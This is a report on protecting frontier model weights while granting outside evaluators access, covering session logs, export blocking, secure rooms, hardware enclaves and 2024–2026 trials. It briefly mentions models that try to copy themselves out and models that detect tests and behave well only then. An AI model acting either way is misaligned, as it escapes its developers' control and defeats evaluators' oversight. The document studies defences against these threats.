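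AI agents now do much of this work, which further reduces the value of recording the person. A researcher may type one instruction and then read a progress report while an agent writes and runs hundreds of programs. Screen video and keystroke logs would capture only the instruction and the report. The developer needs a log of the agent's own commands, linked to the person who started it, and software to review that log, even though the software will raise false alarms. Thiergart and colleagues would keep experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclaves. They also treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. A physical limit on traffic would still apply to such a model, even though fear of dismissal would not restrain it.

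### Whom a recording would deter

The threat of being caught does little to stop careless researchers, because they don't intend to leak anything. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers a language model called LLaMA, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, which they attribute to human and technical errors and weak protection. As with UK Biobank's older downloads, the recipients held their own copies, so no session log could record what they did with them. An environment that blocks exports would prevent most accidents of this kind. A blocked transfer would also give staff a reason to contact the researcher the same day, which worked well in the hospital email trial.

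Recording is most likely to deter a dishonest researcher who works under her own name, because the log would be evidence against her and she could lose her career or go to prison. RAND recommends telling staff, as a deterrent, that the developer monitors their interactions with weights. But a leading model is worth far more than most research datasets. RAND cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who expected a large payment and a safe place to live might accept the risk of being caught.

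In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked after Mistral shared it with business partners. According to Volkov and colleagues, an employee of one of those partners leaked it. Colleagues can sometimes notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had noticed worrying behaviour in almost 40% of the cases where employees were later convicted of taking data. An outside researcher working from home has fewer people around her to notice such behaviour.

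A session log would do almost nothing to deter a state using stolen credentials, because it would point to the account's owner, as with UK Biobank's borrowed accounts. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Such an attacker might also tamper with the records, which is why, under RAND's SL4, they go over a one-way link to a separate network. A physical limit on traffic is a better defence because it applies to every account, whoever is using it.

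Hurel and colleagues recommend both session logging and environments that block exports to protect against model theft. Blocking exports provides nearly all of the protection against a careless researcher or a state.

### What detection is worth once a copy exists

A developer that discovers its model has been stolen has less chance of containing it than UK Biobank had with the Xianyu listings. The developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computers, and the thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

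Detecting a theft is far more useful while the transfer is still going on, and that depends on the speed of the connection. A simple daily check of outgoing traffic on a slow connection can therefore be more useful than an excellent recording of activity on a fast one. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could take the whole terabyte overnight, between checks. At 1 megabit per second, only 10.8 gigabytes, about 1% of the model, could leave in a day. Even on RAND's cautious assumption that 100 gigabytes might be enough, staff would have about nine days to notice.

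A log that reveals a theft of model weights only afterwards still has some value. The developer can use it to close the route before the thief returns for the next model, identify which version was taken, and warn governments and companies about what that version can do. The log may also help the developer clear a researcher whose password was stolen. Records of traffic, logins and commands will usually be more useful for these purposes than video of the researcher's screen.

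## Proposals and trials of remote outside access to model weights

Limiting outgoing traffic makes a model's weights slow to steal, but it doesn't give outside researchers a way to study them. Most outsiders have black-box access, which means their programs send prompts to the model and receive its answers through an API. White-box access also lets a researcher examine the weights and the activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt.

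### Why outsiders want white-box access

In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager made an early attempt to list what outside researchers need. According to Hurel and colleagues, the pair distinguished several kinds of access, including sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They also found little clarity about which functions would be most useful to researchers.

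Tlaie and Farrell argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that evaluators have to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Apollo Research adds in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adapt their behaviour. A model that behaved well only during tests would pass a black-box evaluation, but a researcher who could read its activations might be able to tell that it had detected the test.

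*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to model internals was "highly limited" in January 2026, and outside access in general depended on the developer's discretion. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internals where appropriate, but nobody has settled how much is sufficient.

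### The RUSI taskforce

Hurel and colleagues based their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Google supported the project, but the report does not necessarily represent Google's views.

They use a scale with three levels of access:

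- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and receives basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can see the weights, activations, gradients and training data, along with full documentation.

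Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. They rate reading a model's internals high for both theft and accidental exposure. Even API access gets a medium rating for theft, because someone can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them.

The ratings are too coarse to help a developer choose between designs. Reading a few activations and reading all the weights are in the same row, so both get the high rating for theft. But an evaluator who receives activations from one layer can steal far less than one who can open the weights file.

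Hurel and colleagues include "session logging and review" among their measures against model theft. They class it as a procedural control and make developers and evaluators jointly responsible for it. They also recommend blocking exports, security screening of personnel and hardware enclaves. They do not specify what a session log should contain, who should review it or how often, and most of the rules for data services have the same gap.

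All of this is expert judgment, and Hurel and colleagues did not test any of the controls. They call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. They want developers and evaluators to correct the ratings with data collected from real evaluations.

### LLaMA and the problem with copies

The simplest way to provide white-box access is to send approved researchers the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA. According to Volkov and colleagues, the model leaked a week after Meta announced that it would release it gradually. In June 2023, two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that the company had released LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model" (quoted by Hurel and colleagues).

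A researcher with her own copy of the weights can run any experiment on her own computers without the developer learning anything about her methods. Volkov and colleagues credit the leak with starting a wave of innovation in open models. Researchers can still work this way on models whose developers publish the weights, but results from an open model may not hold for a closed one.

### Four ways to keep the weights in place

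Suppose an outside researcher wants to find out whether a closed model detects when someone is testing it. She has 1,000 private test prompts and wants to compare the model's activations on them with its activations on ordinary requests. The developer could let her do this in at least four ways without giving her a copy of the model.

A recorded remote desktop would give an outside researcher the most freedom. She would log in from her office, write her own code, look at the activations and change the experiment whenever she had a new idea. The developer would block exports, check her results before releasing them, and log her commands, her programs and the traffic leaving the environment, and it could also record her screen. The developer would have to trust her, anyone who might obtain her password, and the software that confines her code.

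The recording would also be a problem for her, because it would give the developer her 1,000 test prompts. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions. If a model is trained on those questions, its later scores on them mean little. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. A log would also let a company follow an investigation into its own product and prepare a response before the researcher had finished, whereas a health data service rarely has such a stake in what its researchers find.

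The developer could limit this by having an independent body hold the log and release entries only when there was evidence of a breach. The developer would then have to rely on that body to notice a theft in progress, or keep its own simple count of outgoing traffic.

A thin terminal or secure room adds control over the researcher's surroundings. Volkov and colleagues propose laptops with no USB port, printer output or video output, and an operating system that does little except identify the user and connect her to the developer's system. Software would monitor for unusual activity and could lock a suspicious terminal remotely. The researcher could still type and see the screen but would have no convenient way to copy a large file.

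A researcher could also photograph the screen, so Volkov and colleagues suggest secure rooms as a stronger option. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, guards stand outside, and staff regularly check for devices left behind. Inside, researchers can work as they wish. The developer has to trust the room's staff and the connection to its servers, but relies much less on the researcher's honesty.

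Volkov and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether a room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. They suggest putting rooms in universities and cities with many AI researchers, or sharing ones that universities already have. Their article is an opinion piece, and they describe no trial.

**An interface that runs only approved operations** would work much as OpenSAFELY does for health records. A researcher would ask it to collect activations from a particular layer, train a small program to tell tests from ordinary requests, and return the program's accuracy. She would never open the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes such an interface, which would reveal "analytical signals" but not the raw weights, with checks on outgoing data that limit how much information can leave.

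As in OpenSAFELY, the log would be a complete list of the researcher's requests. The developer would still have to trust that nobody could reconstruct something valuable by combining permitted requests. The researcher would have to trust the developer to run her requests on the right model and report the results accurately. She could also do only what the interface allowed, a serious limit in a field where researchers keep inventing new methods.

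A **hardware enclave** is a protected region of a processor that runs code on data the computer's operator cannot read. The researcher and the developer would first approve the code. The researcher would then send her prompts into the enclave, and the developer would send the weights. Only the results they had agreed to release would leave the enclave.

| Arrangement | What the researcher can do | What the log can contain | What the parties must trust |
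|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded remote desktop | Write and run her own code, and explore freely | Logins, commands, programs, traffic, perhaps video | The researcher, her password and the confinement software; the developer's handling of the log |
| Thin terminal or secure room | The same, on special equipment or in a fixed place | The same, plus alerts or a record of visits | The terminal or the room's staff; the developer's handling of the log |
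| Approved operations | Only what the interface offers | Every request and result | The limits on each operation; the developer's honesty about the model and results |
| Hardware enclave | Run code that both sides have approved | The approved code, a signed record of the software, perhaps a shared list of actions | The chip maker, the cloud provider and the approved code |

A developer can combine these arrangements. It could put an interface for approved operations inside an enclave, or let researchers explore an older model on a remote desktop and then submit their final experiment to an enclave holding the newest model.

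### How an enclave protects both sides

Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages that nobody can forge. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The chip also calculates a digital fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list, a process called attestation. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to, and send their weights or prompts only if all of them match. Once both have approved the evaluation code, the enclave runs it and sends the results to whoever they have chosen.

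Developers also want to hide parts of the code that runs the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting a developer hide those parts if software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator could then be confident that the hidden code was not copying her prompts, even though she couldn't read it.

Session recording has almost no role in an enclave. The developer reviews the researcher's code before it runs and can refuse to run it, and the approved code takes the place of a log of what the researcher did. The enclave's operating system must have the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login disabled, because an administrator who could log in could change the software after the check.

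The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves do not withstand targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. A developer would therefore take a greater risk by sending its weights to an enclave on an evaluator's machines than by keeping them in an enclave on its own machines.

### Enclave trials from 2024 to 2026

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute. The participants used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for a secret model and secret data. Each side could read and approve all the code and use a shared log to verify every action in the project.

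With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and preparing and approving the code took most of the rest. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation.

In August 2026, Google announced the first trial with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. One set of prompts, which no model had processed before, came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content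 in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the model's responses to either set.

This was an advance for evaluators who want to keep their tests secret, but it did not give them white-box access. AVERI sent prompts and received answers, and nobody outside Google examined the model's activations, so AVERI's access to the model was roughly AL1 on RUSI's scale.

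The trial is also weak evidence that enclaves can protect weights from outsiders. Google developed the model, owned the cloud that held the enclave, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation, so the weights never left Google's infrastructure. AVERI had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require, because Google's engineers could not run the model using only open-source functions and AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect or check against the approved list. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose all of this. Many of them work at Google or OpenMined, which both have an interest in the method's success.

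Work by Pour Demain, a policy group in Brussels, comes closer to white-box research. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the group's proposal for an enclave in which an auditor could collect activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changed, trace which parts of the model handled a prompt, and calculate gradients with respect to the prompt. Controls would restrict and monitor what the auditor took out of the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform.

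Pour Demain tested the method on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight processors. It collected activations with vllm-lens, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). This work took 33–38% longer in the enclave, so a ten-hour experiment would take up to nearly 14 hours. The table gives the timings reported by McCann-Sayles and Verma. These seem to come from a second model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate percentages for GLM-5.1.

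| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step-by-step running, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Step-by-step running, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Normally, the graphics processor records a sequence of instructions and replays it for each new token. The tool has to stop at every layer to copy the activations, so the main processor must send instructions one at a time. The enclave encrypts this traffic, but most of the delay comes from sending the instructions individually, which makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave.

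Older enclaves were much less practical. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that cost 21.7 times as much as running the same benchmarks on a graphics processor. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the underlying hardware is now ready for use, but developers still need to build and test the layer for examining a model's internals. That work, rather than speed, is now the main obstacle. Pour Demain's test is a step towards such a layer, although GLM-5.1's weights are already public, so a leak would have done no harm.

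### What developers have allowed

Access to closed models grew considerably during 2026, mostly without enclaves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot from February to March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). Hurel and colleagues class raw chains of thought as AL2, so the pilot went beyond ordinary API access but did not provide access to weights.

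In June, METR (2026) ran its capability tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an API as part of a preliminary evaluation. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

Britain's government institute also assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but it often had little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A three-day approval process would take up almost half of a seven-day window. A recorded remote desktop would suit such short tests better than an enclave, because the researcher could start at once and the developer could review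 the log later.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like that of employees. In response, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter listing conditions for this access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR.

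EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. The Chinese technology news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) adds that they can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and cannot veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. OpenAI had not announced a similar arrangement by then.

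This arrangement is closer to a secure room than to remote access, because METR's staff work on the developer's premises and equipment. The company would have good reason to log activity on its own computers, but the arrangement alone does not show that it records METR's sessions or that the team can open the weights.

Anthropic's right to remove information resembles output checking at a data service, because the company decides what may leave. But Anthropic is checking a report about itself rather than protecting patients. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which of them depended on the missing evidence, but readers have to take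 part of METR's reasoning on trust.

Some evaluators work directly on closed weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues report that such access goes mainly to people with close relationships to a developer, such as its employees. But none of these accounts describes a developer giving an outsider a logged remote session on closed weights.

Such sessions may still have taken place, because evaluators do not always disclose their access. In comments on the mid-2026 online essay *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee wrote that METR had made no public statements about its actual levels of access. A colleague corrected this to exclude models whose evaluations METR had already published. Another commenter suggested that an organisation might keep special access secret because it makes the organisation a target for hackers. Such secrecy is sensible security, but it also prevents other developers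 and evaluators from learning whether an arrangement worked.

### Security against scrutiny

Supporters of wider access argue that a developer should not be the only one able to look inside a model that could harm the public. *Model access for third-parties* argues mainly for letting outsiders use the best models to speed up their own safety work, out of concern that developers will increasingly keep those models to themselves. A commenter considers access for studying the models comparably important, and wants interfaces that let outsiders fine-tune them and examine their internals.

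Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that a good evaluation requires expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A developer can avoid giving anyone new access to the weights by running white-box tests itself and showing outsiders the results. But outsiders would then depend on the developer to choose the tests, and might never hear about those it decided not to run.

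Developers have good reason to worry about security, because the weights are valuable and there are many ways to lose them. Each outside account is another that a thief could take over, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to defend its computers as well as a large AI company does. The commenter on *Model access for third-parties* replies that the added risk can be small if there are few outsiders, for example a fifth as many as the employees who already have access.

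The added risk of account theft depends on how secure the outside accounts are. If they were as secure as employees' accounts, adding one outside account for every five employee accounts would raise expected account thefts by about 20%. If each outside account were three times as likely to be taken over, the rise would be about 60%. A developer could offset the added risk by giving outsiders narrower access than employees have, which an interface for approved operations does by design.

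The same commenter expects developers to rely less on trust in their own staff as models become more capable, and so to build systems that remain safe even if an attacker gets an employee's access. Those systems would also make it easier to admit outsiders. This is a good argument for building the interface soon, since a developer has to guard against dishonest employees and stolen staff passwords whether or not it admits outsiders.

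*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope. A developer could start by offering outsiders a recorded remote desktop on an older closed model, whose theft would do less damage. Its own security staff could try to smuggle out a harmless file the same size as the model. The developer could then publish how much they got out and whether the traffic limit, the session log or a reviewer stopped them.
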